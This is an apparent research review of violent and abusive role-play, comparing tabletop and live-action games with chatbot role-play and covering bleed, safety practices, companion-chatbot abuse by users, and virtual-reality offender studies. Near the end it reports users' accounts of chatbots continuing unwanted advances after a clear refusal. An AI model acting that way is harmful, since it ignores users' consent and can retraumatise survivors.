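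The studies are therefore decent evidence against the idea that the typical player is disturbed or criminal. They can't rule out a small average effect or a serious effect on a few people. They also didn't separate players whose characters tortured prisoners from players whose characters negotiated, so they provide little evidence about the effects of violent scenes.

### Moral reasoning and therapy

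In one experiment that did include violence in the story, players' moral reasoning improved. For *Imaginative Role-Playing as a Medium for Moral Development*, Wright, Weissglass and Casey (2020) had 12 students play six sessions of about four hours each in a game based on *Dungeons & Dragons*. The group had to settle moral dilemmas together, such as whether to torture a prisoner for information. The players improved on the Defining Issues Test, which measures how people weigh different considerations in a dilemma. Two control groups didn't show the same improvement.

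Twelve people is a very small sample, and someone who reasons better about torture on a questionnaire won't necessarily behave better. The improvement may also have come from arguing with the other players. A student who wanted to torture the prisoner had to defend the idea to people who might disagree, whereas a chatbot user can have one character torture another without having to persuade anyone. *Steal the Gold or Save the City?* (McCarthy, Patzke and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar five-session group for five women in a correctional setting.

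Some therapists also use the game. A case report, *Dungeons and Dragons*, describes a deeply isolated young adult whose therapist used events in the game as a safe way to discuss his feelings. Henrich and Worthington reviewed 13 studies of the game and found potential psychological benefits and no link with harmful ways of coping. They call the results "promising, but preliminary". Their search left out unpublished work, and disappointing results are more likely to go unpublished.

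Therapeutic role-play also has risks. Participants have sometimes immersed themselves so deeply in other perspectives that their sense of who they were changed, especially if it was weak to begin with. Fantasy and reality can also blur when a scenario is very personal, which is another reason to worry more about a chatbot playing the user's ex-boyfriend than about one playing a carter in a tavern. In therapy, a trained person is at least present to notice these problems.

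### Bleed and alibi

Role-players use the word "bleed" for feelings or attitudes that pass between player and character. A player who has had a bad day at work may make their character short-tempered, and a player whose character has just lost a fight may stay angry on the way home. Montola, in *The Positive Negative Experience in Extreme Role-Playing*, calls the first "bleed in" and the second "bleed out". He also distinguishes direct bleed, in which the player feels what the character feels, from indirect bleed, such as a player's guilt over the acts of a character who has no remorse.

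This distinction helps test what role-play does. If Tam enjoys beating Orrin and the user comes away enjoying the thought of hitting people, that is direct bleed and would support the rehearsal hypothesis. If the user comes away ashamed, that is indirect bleed and might make him less likely to hit anyone. Users in both cases would give the same answer to a question such as "Did the scene affect you?"

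Bleed doesn't require a human partner. Annika Waern wrote about bleed in a computer game in a 2010 conference paper published by DiGRA, an association of games researchers. The paper's title, "I'm in love with someone that doesn't exist!!", is a quotation from a player.

Role-players also use the term "alibi" for the social permission that a game gives people to do things they normally wouldn't. A player who insults a friend can say "my character did it" and keep the friendship. This resembles the excuses that video game players make to themselves, but at a table the other players also have to accept that it was only the character talking. If a player keeps choosing to humiliate the same friend's character, the others may stop accepting the alibi. A chatbot user needs no one's acceptance, so the user's alibi can't fail in that way.

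### Fifteen players of deliberately distressing games

Markus Montola interviewed 15 people who had played one of two games designed to produce strong bleed. Such games keep the alibi but weaken the feeling of protection that play usually gives. Ten of the 15 had played *Gang Rape*, a two-hour Swedish game about the crime and its aftermath. Its designer, Tobias Wrigstad, intended it partly as a protest at how hard it was to get convictions. The players describe the attack aloud, without touching each other. The attackers' players must keep eye contact with the victim's player and may not pause or repeat themselves, while the victim's player decides what the attackers feel. The characters have almost no personality, so that players can't hide behind them.

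The other five had played *The Journey*, a three-hour story about four starving people in a ruined world who eventually murder and eat one of their group. Players follow instructions for what has to happen in each of the 26 scenes and decide only how and why it happens.

Most of the players reacted physically. One nearly vomited, and another shook during the attack, was still shaking at lunch, and described smells and tastes that felt "intensely real", although the players had only talked. Speech without props or pictures can therefore upset people a great deal, which weakens the argument that typed violence must be too faint to matter. But a chatbot user doesn't have to look anyone in the eye, and Montola's players were also trying to have an intense experience. One player felt nothing, even though he had watched others shake and was waiting for the same thing to happen to him.

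*The Journey* also shows that a player can be deeply affected without controlling the plot. One player said she had never had such a strong desire to change things, but she couldn't act on it, like the readers who wish a murdered girl had stayed at home. Another compared dark role-playing games to novels and films about the same themes, but found the relationship different because of "interacting with characters in a way you don't when reading a story". Chatbots also offer this interaction.

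Almost all the players were glad they had taken part, and many thought they had learned something, for instance about peer pressure or their own limits. They were sceptical about how much they had learned, and one said he still had no idea what rape was like. *The Asylum Seekers Larp* (Bjørkelo and Jørgensen, 2018) describes similar "positive discomfort" in a live-action game.

Montola's interviews are good evidence that people can find such scenes both horrible and worthwhile. They can't show how common bad experiences are, because these were veteran players who had chosen to play, many with 10 to 20 years' experience. Montola didn't interview one person who had left *The Journey* early, and someone else declined to talk about a third game because of a bad experience. He also didn't measure how the players treated other people in the weeks after playing.

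### Agreed limits, stop signals and talking afterwards

Groups that play disturbing scenes usually take precautions. Before the game, they may agree on subjects to leave out and others to mention only briefly, without acting them out. During the game, a player can use an agreed word or tap a card to stop or skip a scene without explaining why. Afterwards, the players hold a debrief, in which they step out of character and discuss what happened.

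Montola's interviews suggest that knowing what to expect affects how players feel about a game afterward. Everyone who played *Gang Rape* had to read the whole booklet first, and none of those he interviewed regretted playing. Players of *The Journey* learned of its worst events only as they happened, and one hated the game so much that he still had bad feelings about it when Montola spoke to him. The games differ in too many other ways to be sure that foreknowledge made the difference, but the contrast suggests that chatbot users may find a violent scene harder to take when the chatbot introduces it without warning than when they asked for it.

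Stop signals seem less reliable than they sound, because a player who doesn't want to let his friends down may not interrupt them. Players felt they owed each other a powerful experience, and some thought that stopping halfway would feel worse than reaching the end. The man who hated *The Journey* cried and had trouble breathing but stayed, possibly out of respect for the others.

Players had more faith in debriefs. One player described two, the first lasting about 15 minutes straight after the game and the second ten hours later, and considered both vital. But another player felt too guilty about his character's acts to ask for attention, so a debrief may not reach everyone who needs it.

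No trial seems to have tested whether any of these practices works. Research on real trauma shows that people's confidence in a debrief isn't enough. In 2002, Suzanna Rose and colleagues pooled trials of a single counselling session soon after a traumatic event and found that it didn't prevent post-traumatic stress disorder. A distressing game is much milder than a trauma, and a chat among friends is different from counselling, but players who feel better after talking might have felt better by the next day anyway.

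Stop signals, such as tapping a card, and debriefs exist to protect players from distress. A player who enjoys acting out a beating has no reason to tap the card. If violent role-play makes some people more aggressive, a stop signal would do little about it, though a debrief might help if the others told such a player that he had seemed to enjoy the violence too much.

### What a chatbot lacks and what it could imitate

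| | Group at a table | Chatbot role-play | Could a chatbot provide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objections | Other players can refuse to go along | The model may refuse, but the user can try again | Only in part |
| Consequences | The game master and the dice decide | The user can delete them | Yes, if the user can't delete them |
| An end | People go home | None until the user stops | Yes, with a time limit |
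| Agreed limits | The group discusses them | Company filters and the user's own instructions | Yes |
| Talk afterwards | With people who were there | Only if the user asks for it | In form |
| People who know the player | Usually | None | No |
| Pressure to continue | Sometimes strong | None from other players | Not needed |

Suppose Tam's player announces that Tam keeps hitting Orrin after Orrin surrenders. Another player might have her character drag Tam away, or say out of character that she isn't enjoying this. The game master might have Orrin's brothers come through the door, and a bad dice roll could leave Tam on the floor. Tam's player can argue, but he can't make the others reverse any of this.

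A company could build some of this into a chatbot. Software could keep a record of injuries and witnesses, so that Orrin still limps a week later and the innkeeper refuses to serve Tam. It could roll dice that the user can't reroll. The chatbot could also agree on limits with the user before a violent scene, or step out of the story afterwards and ask how the user feels. Stackpole's approach of making fights so dangerous that players look for another way out would also work in a chat.

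Many users, however, want control over the story. Ma and colleagues describe Character.AI users as both performers and directors, who play a part and also shape everyone else's. In tabletop games, different people mostly fill those roles. A chatbot user who can delete Orrin's brothers doesn't have to face them as a consequence, and a platform that prevented such deletions might lose him to one that allowed them.

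Another player's objection is even harder for a chatbot to imitate. When a friend says she isn't enjoying the scene, a player has to consider her feelings and whether she will come back next week. A chatbot can produce the same sentence, but a user who believes it has no feelings has less reason to care. Ma and colleagues point out that people bring their social identities to role-play with other people, but may not apply ordinary social norms to a chatbot.

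The amount of play differs too. If five people play together for four hours a week and share the time equally, each gets 48 minutes of attention. Character.AI users average 120 minutes a day, or 14 hours a week, all of it centred on one user, though most of that time may involve no violence.

Human groups also have disadvantages compared with chatbots. Players can egg each other on, and a player can be cruel to a real person under cover of the game. Someone who wants to leave a violent chat can close the app without disappointing anybody, which would clearly have been better for the player who forced himself through *The Journey*.

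Even so, the reassuring results from tabletop games may not apply to people who play alone with a chatbot, because several explanations for those results depend on playing in a group. Stackpole argued that gaming groups protect teenagers by giving them close friends who will notice if something is wrong. DeRenard and Kline suggested that players felt their lives had more meaning because they belonged to a club. A chatbot provides neither a group of friends nor a club, so someone who gives up a weekly game to chat at home loses both protections.

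Some tabletop role-playing games can be played alone. *Tunnels & Trolls*, one of the earliest rivals of *Dungeons & Dragons*, was known for its solo adventures, and Stackpole wrote six of them. Research on solo players would be a useful comparison, but psychologists seem to have studied only groups.

An experiment could have some people play the tavern fight with three other players and a human game master, others with only a human game master, and others with a chatbot as game master. It could then count how many stop when Orrin surrenders. If people stop more often with only a human game master than with a chatbot, a human presence makes a difference. If they stop more often only in the larger group, it may take other players to get them to stop.

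## Playing the abuser and playing the victim

In the tavern fight, the user plays the man who throws the punches. On Character.AI, the chatbot more often plays the violent character, and the user plays the person being threatened. A study that counted both as violent role-play would mix people who practise hurting someone with people who imagine being hurt, and the two groups could develop very different habits and beliefs.

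### Dangerous boyfriends

Kieserman and colleagues, who read public descriptions of Character.AI's chatbots, also recorded whether the character and the user had unequal power. They counted financial power (a rich chief executive), social power (an employer with "you" as his maid) and physical power (a warlord who has burned down a village). The character usually had more power than the user.

| Feature of the description | 1,468 most popular characters | 1,000 random characters |
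|---|---:|---:|
| Intimate relationship with the user | 63% | 51% |
| Unequal power | 26% | 16% |
| Jealous, possessive or controlling attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Danger or forced closeness, such as a kidnapping | 10% | 10% |

Popular characters are more often romantic, but that probably doesn't fully explain why their relationships more often have unequal power. Even if every unequal relationship were romantic, the share of romances with unequal power would still be higher among popular characters (26/63, or 41%) than among random ones (16/51, or 31%). Dangerous situations are no more common among popular characters, so users may be looking for a domineering partner more than for danger in general. These percentages are approximate because the researchers found it harder to agree on power imbalance than on obvious signs of jealousy.

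In some of these stories, violence is an obstacle to love. In one description, an abusive man doesn't love "you", but "you" have found a way to make him fall in love. Kieserman and colleagues compare such plots to romantic fantasy novels like *A Court of Thorns and Roses*, which retell old tales of a woman who falls in love with her captor. NYU Tandon's summary of the research, *Love, Power and Fantasy in the Age of AI Companions*, notes that users can now take part in these stories instead of only reading them. Although its subtitle refers to findings from "thousands of chatbot interactions", the researchers studied descriptions and forum posts and had no access to the chats.

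A user who plays the victim still controls the story. Someone playing a mafia boss's frightened assistant can delete the boss's threat, rewrite his reply so that he apologizes, or close the app. A reader of the same plot can only stop reading, and a real victim has none of these options. Much of the appeal may be feeling threatened while staying in control. If so, enjoying the scene is weak evidence of what the user would accept from a real boyfriend.

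### Men who abuse companion chatbots

Users who play the abuser have attracted more press coverage. Fortune (2022) reported on users of Replika, an app that gives each user a single companion, who boasted on Reddit about mistreating their "AI girlfriends". One man described insulting his companion and pretending to hit her, then begging for forgiveness. Another user thought that practising abuse in private could lead to abuse of real people (the rehearsal hypothesis), but also that taking aggression out on a chatbot was far better than abusing a person (the catharsis hypothesis).

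*Violent Delights Have Violent Ends*, a master's-style overview from the University of Gothenburg, examines 16 Reddit posts about physical or psychological violence against Replika girlfriends. It sorts the material into four themes: violence and aggression, experimentation or curiosity, dominance, and pleasure. It proposes playful behaviour and short-term aggression within the virtual world as two possible outcomes for users.

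The themes are useful as a list of motives to ask about. Someone who insults a chatbot to find out how it will respond has a different motive from someone who enjoys dominating it. But 16 posts are too few to show how common each motive is. Even in a random sample of that size, a motive present in one post in ten would be missed entirely about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶ = 0.185). These posts also weren't a random sample of users. They were chosen for their violence, and some contained opinions about abuse rather than accounts of it.

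The thesis also can't test whether the aggression stays virtual, because Reddit posts don't show how the men treated anyone else. It isn't independent evidence for the General Aggression Model either, because it uses that model to interpret the posts.

### Partners who give in, forgive and forget

A person who abuses a real partner risks consequences. The partner may argue back, tell her sister, call the police or leave, although fear, money or children often prevent her. A companion chatbot can't leave or tell a relative about the abuse.

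The chatbot may not be completely submissive. In Reddit screenshots from 2022 and 2023, Chu and colleagues found that chatbots' replies became angrier than usual after a user's angry outburst. On average, though, the replies expressed less anger and disgust than users' messages did, and more joy and optimism. They also matched users' joy more closely than their anger. When a user's message scored one point higher for joy, the reply scored 0.333 higher, compared with 0.113 for anger. If a user shouts at such a chatbot and then cheers up, its replies will probably match the cheerfulness more closely than they matched the anger.

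A companion character may forgive abuse more readily in a long chat, because the text that the model receives may no longer include the early messages. If the character's description says that she adores the user and last week's abuse has dropped out of that text, the model will probably produce an adoring reply. The user can get the same result immediately by deleting the scene.

The man in Fortune's report went through something like the "cycle of violence" that the psychologist Lenore Walker described in 1979 after interviewing abused women. In this cycle, tension builds, the abuser attacks, and then he apologizes and becomes loving. Not every abusive relationship follows this pattern. If people learn from the responses they get, a chatbot partner that always accepts the apology could teach a user that apologizing settles the matter. The counsellors became less empathetic when simulated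 patients didn't reward empathy, which suggests that this kind of learning is possible. Nobody seems to have tested whether it happens with role-played abuse.

Chu and colleagues warn that permissive settings can erode people's norms of empathy and consent. They cite earlier theory to support this, and their screenshots don't show how users behave elsewhere.

### Sexualized games and beliefs about assault

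Experiments on games have tested for changes in attitudes rather than behaviour. Many use a questionnaire to measure "rape myth acceptance", or agreement with false beliefs that excuse sexual assault, for example by blaming the victim.

In 2012, Victoria Beck and colleagues tested the effects of a video game that showed women as sexual objects and as targets of violence. Some participants saw the game and others didn't. Only some people in each group answered the questionnaire beforehand, so the researchers could check whether answering it once affected later answers. After seeing the game, men accepted more rape myths, but women didn't.

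In a 2013 virtual reality study, Jesse Fox, Jeremy Bailenson and Liz Tricase gave each woman a sexualized or an ordinarily dressed avatar with either her own face or a stranger's. Women who saw their own face on a sexualized avatar accepted more rape myths than the others. This suggests that a character may have more influence when it represents the user personally, which could matter for people who role-play under their own name. The experiment involved no violence, however, so it isn't evidence about playing a victim.

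Later work has mostly been less alarming. In 2016, Alessandro Gabbiadini and colleagues reported that a violent, sexist game strengthened masculine beliefs among male students who identified with its main character, and that these beliefs were associated with less empathy for female victims. Christopher Ferguson and Brent Donnellan reanalysed the data the following year and concluded that the result wasn't robust. Johannes Breuer and colleagues followed German players for three years and found no link between time spent playing and sexist attitudes, although they measured time spent on games in general, not on sexist games specifically. A 2022 meta-analysis by Ferguson and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.04 between sexualized games and sexist attitudes, which was not statistically significant.

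It is fair to conclude that such games have little or no average effect on attitudes. Ferguson has been a party to these disputes for years, but overturning his estimate would take several large, preregistered experiments with clear effects. The estimate applies only loosely to chatbots, because few of these games have the player write the abuse, and none has a victim who answers in detail and forgives the player afterwards.

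### Whether cruelty to machines spreads to people

Immanuel Kant argued that someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard in his dealings with people. The robotics researcher Kate Darling has extended the argument to robots that people treat as if they were alive. Someone who has to suppress sympathy to kick a robot dog may find it easier to suppress it for a real dog.

Critics can reply that a dog feels pain and a robot doesn't, and that people know the difference. People were evidently less reluctant to hurt a robot when Christoph Bartneck and colleagues repeated Milgram's obedience experiment in 2005 with a robot in place of the human victim. Every participant continued to the maximum voltage, compared with 65% of Milgram's volunteers.

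People aren't indifferent to how machines are treated, however. In 2013, Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed people videos of someone being friendly to a toy dinosaur robot or tormenting it. Viewers were more physiologically aroused and felt worse when they watched the robot being tormented. This supports Darling's assumption that people have some sympathy for machines to lose. It doesn't show that losing it affects how they treat other people.

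The evidence on that step is thin and mixed. In a 2019 survey, Nathan Burton and James Gaskin found no link between how politely adults spoke to digital assistants and how politely they treated other people. But in a 2021 experiment by Alexis Hiniker and colleagues, a talking program taught 22 children to say a made-up word whenever it spoke too slowly. About two-thirds later used the word when a parent spoke slowly, but fewer than one in five used it with a researcher.

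The experiment shows that a person can pick up a way of speaking from a machine and use it with other people, perhaps more readily with family than with strangers. But a harmless word is very different from an insult, and the children may simply have been sharing a joke. If cruelty to chatbots spreads in the same way, a survey about manners towards people in general could miss it, so researchers would need to ask partners and relatives how the user treats them.

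### Putting offenders in the victim's place

If playing an abuser can make people harsher, playing a victim might make them kinder. Rehabilitation programmes for violent partners rely on this idea. *Virtual reality for the rehabilitation and prevention of intimate partner violence*, a research review, describes programmes in which offenders watch films, read victims' accounts or role-play the victim. These methods require offenders to use their imagination and want to understand the victim, but many offenders attend only because a court ordered them to.

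Virtual reality leaves participants less to imagine. In *Offenders become the victim in virtual reality*, Seinfeld, Arroyo-Palacios and colleagues (2018) gave 20 male domestic violence offenders and 19 men with no history of violence a virtual woman's body that moved as they moved. A virtual man came in, verbally abused the participant, threw a telephone on the floor and came uncomfortably close. He shouted "Shut up!" if the participant spoke and "Look at me!" if the participant looked away.

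Before and after this, the men saw photographs of faces for a tenth of a second each and chose between two emotions, such as fear and happiness. The researchers calculated each man's sensitivity, *d′*, which measures how well he distinguishes the emotions regardless of which answer he favours. They separately calculated his bias towards answering "happy", *c*. For fear in women's faces, offenders began with an average *d′* of 2.44 and the other men with 2.73.

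These scores give an estimate of the share of fearful faces a man labels correctly, Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*), where Φ is the area under a bell curve up to that point. With average biases (*c*) of 0.17 and 0.11, offenders recognized roughly 85% of the frightened women and the other men roughly 90%. The deficit was modest, and most offenders could usually recognize fear.

After the virtual abuse, offenders' sensitivity to women's fear improved more than the other men's. Seinfeld and colleagues put the probability that offenders improved more at 0.99, given their data and statistical model, but this doesn't mean that the improvement was large. The other men improved more at recognizing women's anger, with a probability of 0.90, so the experience didn't simply make offenders better at reading faces.

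The experiment had no group of offenders who spent the same time in a peaceful virtual scene. Offenders started with lower scores, so they had more room to improve with practice. Some of their low scores may also have been due to bad luck, which usually wouldn't recur on a second test. The researchers chose not to analyse the empathy questionnaires because offenders tended to give answers that made them look good.

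Recognizing fear doesn't necessarily make someone kinder either. A man who shouts at his partner to frighten her may become better at it if he can tell when it works. Seinfeld and colleagues measured how well participants recognized fear but didn't check whether they were less violent at home afterward.

*Being the Victim of Intimate Partner Violence in Virtual Reality* compared the victim's viewpoint with an observer's in men who weren't offenders. The more the men identified with the woman, the more their prejudice against women fell. If identifying with her reduced their prejudice, a novel that makes readers care about an abused woman might have some of the same effect. The correlation could also mean that men who were already open to changing their minds found it easier to identify with her.

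### From a bar to an obedience experiment

Neyret, Navarro and colleagues (2020) studied behaviour rather than perception in *An Embodied Perspective as a Victim of Sexual Harassment in Virtual Reality*. Forty men sat in a virtual bar among a group of male characters who began to harass a woman sitting alone. The participants then relived the scene, half as the woman and half as another man in the group. Twenty more men spent 150 seconds in the empty bar.

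A week later, all 60 took part in a virtual version of Milgram's experiment. The same male characters urged them to give electric shocks to a virtual woman. After the ninth shock she demanded to be let out, and one of the men said that women always exaggerate. Participants who had relived the harassment as the woman gave about half as many shocks as those who had relived it as a man. The men who had seen only the empty bar came in between.

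This is the best evidence that the role a person plays can affect how he later treats a character, and the effect lasted a week. But playing the woman may have made men less willing to give shocks, and sitting with the harassers twice may have made others more willing, so the large gap between the two roles could reflect both effects. Neyret and colleagues acknowledge that a study with good intentions can have harmful results. *Sexual Violence in Virtual Reality*, a review of the field, judges that playing the woman helped less than the researchers had hoped.

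Each group had 20 men, so the true difference could be much smaller. The researchers assigned the men to groups according to when they arrived, which is less reliable than random assignment. On the harassers' side, other characters led the harassment and the participant could object, so he wasn't quite playing an abuser. The later victim was also virtual, so the experiment doesn't show how the men would treat a real woman.

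A chatbot user could imitate the design by playing the tavern fight first as Tam and then as Orrin. In the second version, the user would type Orrin's pleas and the chatbot would decide whether Tam stopped. Unlike the men in the virtual bar, the user would have no virtual body and could escape by deleting Tam's next punch. Researchers could test the exercise easily, but they would also need to include people who played Tam twice and people who played neither character.

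### Survivors who replay abuse

Some users play the victim because they have been one, or because a similar situation once overwhelmed them. Kieserman and colleagues quote a Reddit user who role-played situations that had set off mental health episodes. The user valued the control and the certainty that nobody could get hurt, and described this as an important part of recovery. Namvarpour and colleagues quote a user who found painful experiences easier to approach through fiction, and another who could describe panic more easily in a scene than in conversation.

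Several established therapies seem to work similarly. In prolonged exposure, which the psychologist Edna Foa developed, a patient repeatedly describes a traumatic memory aloud in the present tense. In imagery rehearsal, the patient writes a new version of a nightmare and practises it while awake. In a 2001 study by Barry Krakow and colleagues of 168 women who had survived sexual assault, imagery rehearsal reduced nightmares and symptoms of post-traumatic stress compared with waiting for treatment.

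AVATAR therapy is even closer to role-play with a chatbot. It treats people who hear hostile voices, some of which resemble a past abuser. The patient confronts a computer-generated face while the therapist speaks for it and makes it less domineering over several sessions. In a 2018 trial with 150 patients, Tom Craig and colleagues found that the voices were less severe at 12 weeks in patients given AVATAR therapy than in those given supportive counselling, but the two groups no longer differed clearly at 24 weeks.

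Therapists do several things in these treatments that a chatbot normally doesn't. They check beforehand whether the patient is ready and choose how difficult each step should be. In prolonged exposure, the therapist helps the patient stay with the memory instead of skipping the worst part, then discusses what the memory means, including any belief that the abuse was the patient's fault. The therapist also notices if the patient panics or loses touch with where they are.

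In a chat, the user can easily skip the worst part by deleting it. This may make the scene bearable, but someone who always deletes the same moment never learns that they can face it. The chatbot can also add things that never happened. A survivor knows how the remembered abuse ended, but a new scene can contain a new threat. Bowman and colleagues point out that controlled exposure to violence in virtual reality can serve as treatment, but also raise the possibility of side effects for vulnerable people.

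People can also lose control of the role-play. Some users in Namvarpour and colleagues' study reported that chatbots continued unwanted advances after a clear refusal, and one had to edit the chatbot's replies to stop the advances. For a survivor, being ignored after saying no could repeat the most harmful part of the experience. These few accounts show that people use role-play in this way and that some find it helpful. They don't show how many others it hurts, and no trial seems to have compared it with therapy or a waiting list.

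### What users come to expect

A user who repeatedly plays the partner of a jealous, threatening man might start to see his behaviour as a normal part of love. Reading about such men raises the same concern. In a 2014 survey of 655 American women aged 18 to 24, Amy Bonomi and colleagues found that those who had read at least the first *Fifty Shades* novel were 25% more likely than non-readers to have had a partner who shouted or swore at them. The survey can't show whether the book influenced their choices or whether women with such partners were more interested in it.

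How a story presents an abusive man may matter more than what he does. In a 2018 experiment, Julia Lippman showed women films about a man who wouldn't stop pursuing a woman. A film that made him frightening reduced acceptance of myths about stalking, while a romantic comedy increased it only among women who found the film realistic or absorbing. The romantic descriptions on Character.AI are closer to the comedy, and users who take part in the story may be more absorbed than viewers. But a user can make the man frightening or have the victim leave him.

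The posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, probably written by teenagers, describe changed expectations. One user wrote that the chatbot gave them most of what they wanted, so real people found it harder to measure up. Such higher expectations are nearly the opposite of learning to tolerate abuse. Another said that role-play had helped them work out what they did and didn't want from a relationship, and a third gained the confidence to tell a crush how they felt.

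One other user realized that the characters they often played were changing how they behaved and saw their own personality, and another was uncomfortable with how much they were starting to resemble their characters. Neither said in their post whether these characters were abusers, victims or neither. If such changes are common, someone who always plays a person who gives in could be practising that response, much as a user who always plays Tam practises making threats.

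Namvarpour and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that ignores a refusal may teach young users that consent is negotiable. This is a reasonable worry, but their study didn't measure what users believed about consent. Their method also favoured bad experiences. The search gave extra weight to posts that combined attachment with distress or social problems, and the software that selected quotations prioritised signs of dependence. Users who enjoyed a story about a dangerous boyfriend and thought no more about it had little reason to post, and the search would probably have missed their posts if they did.
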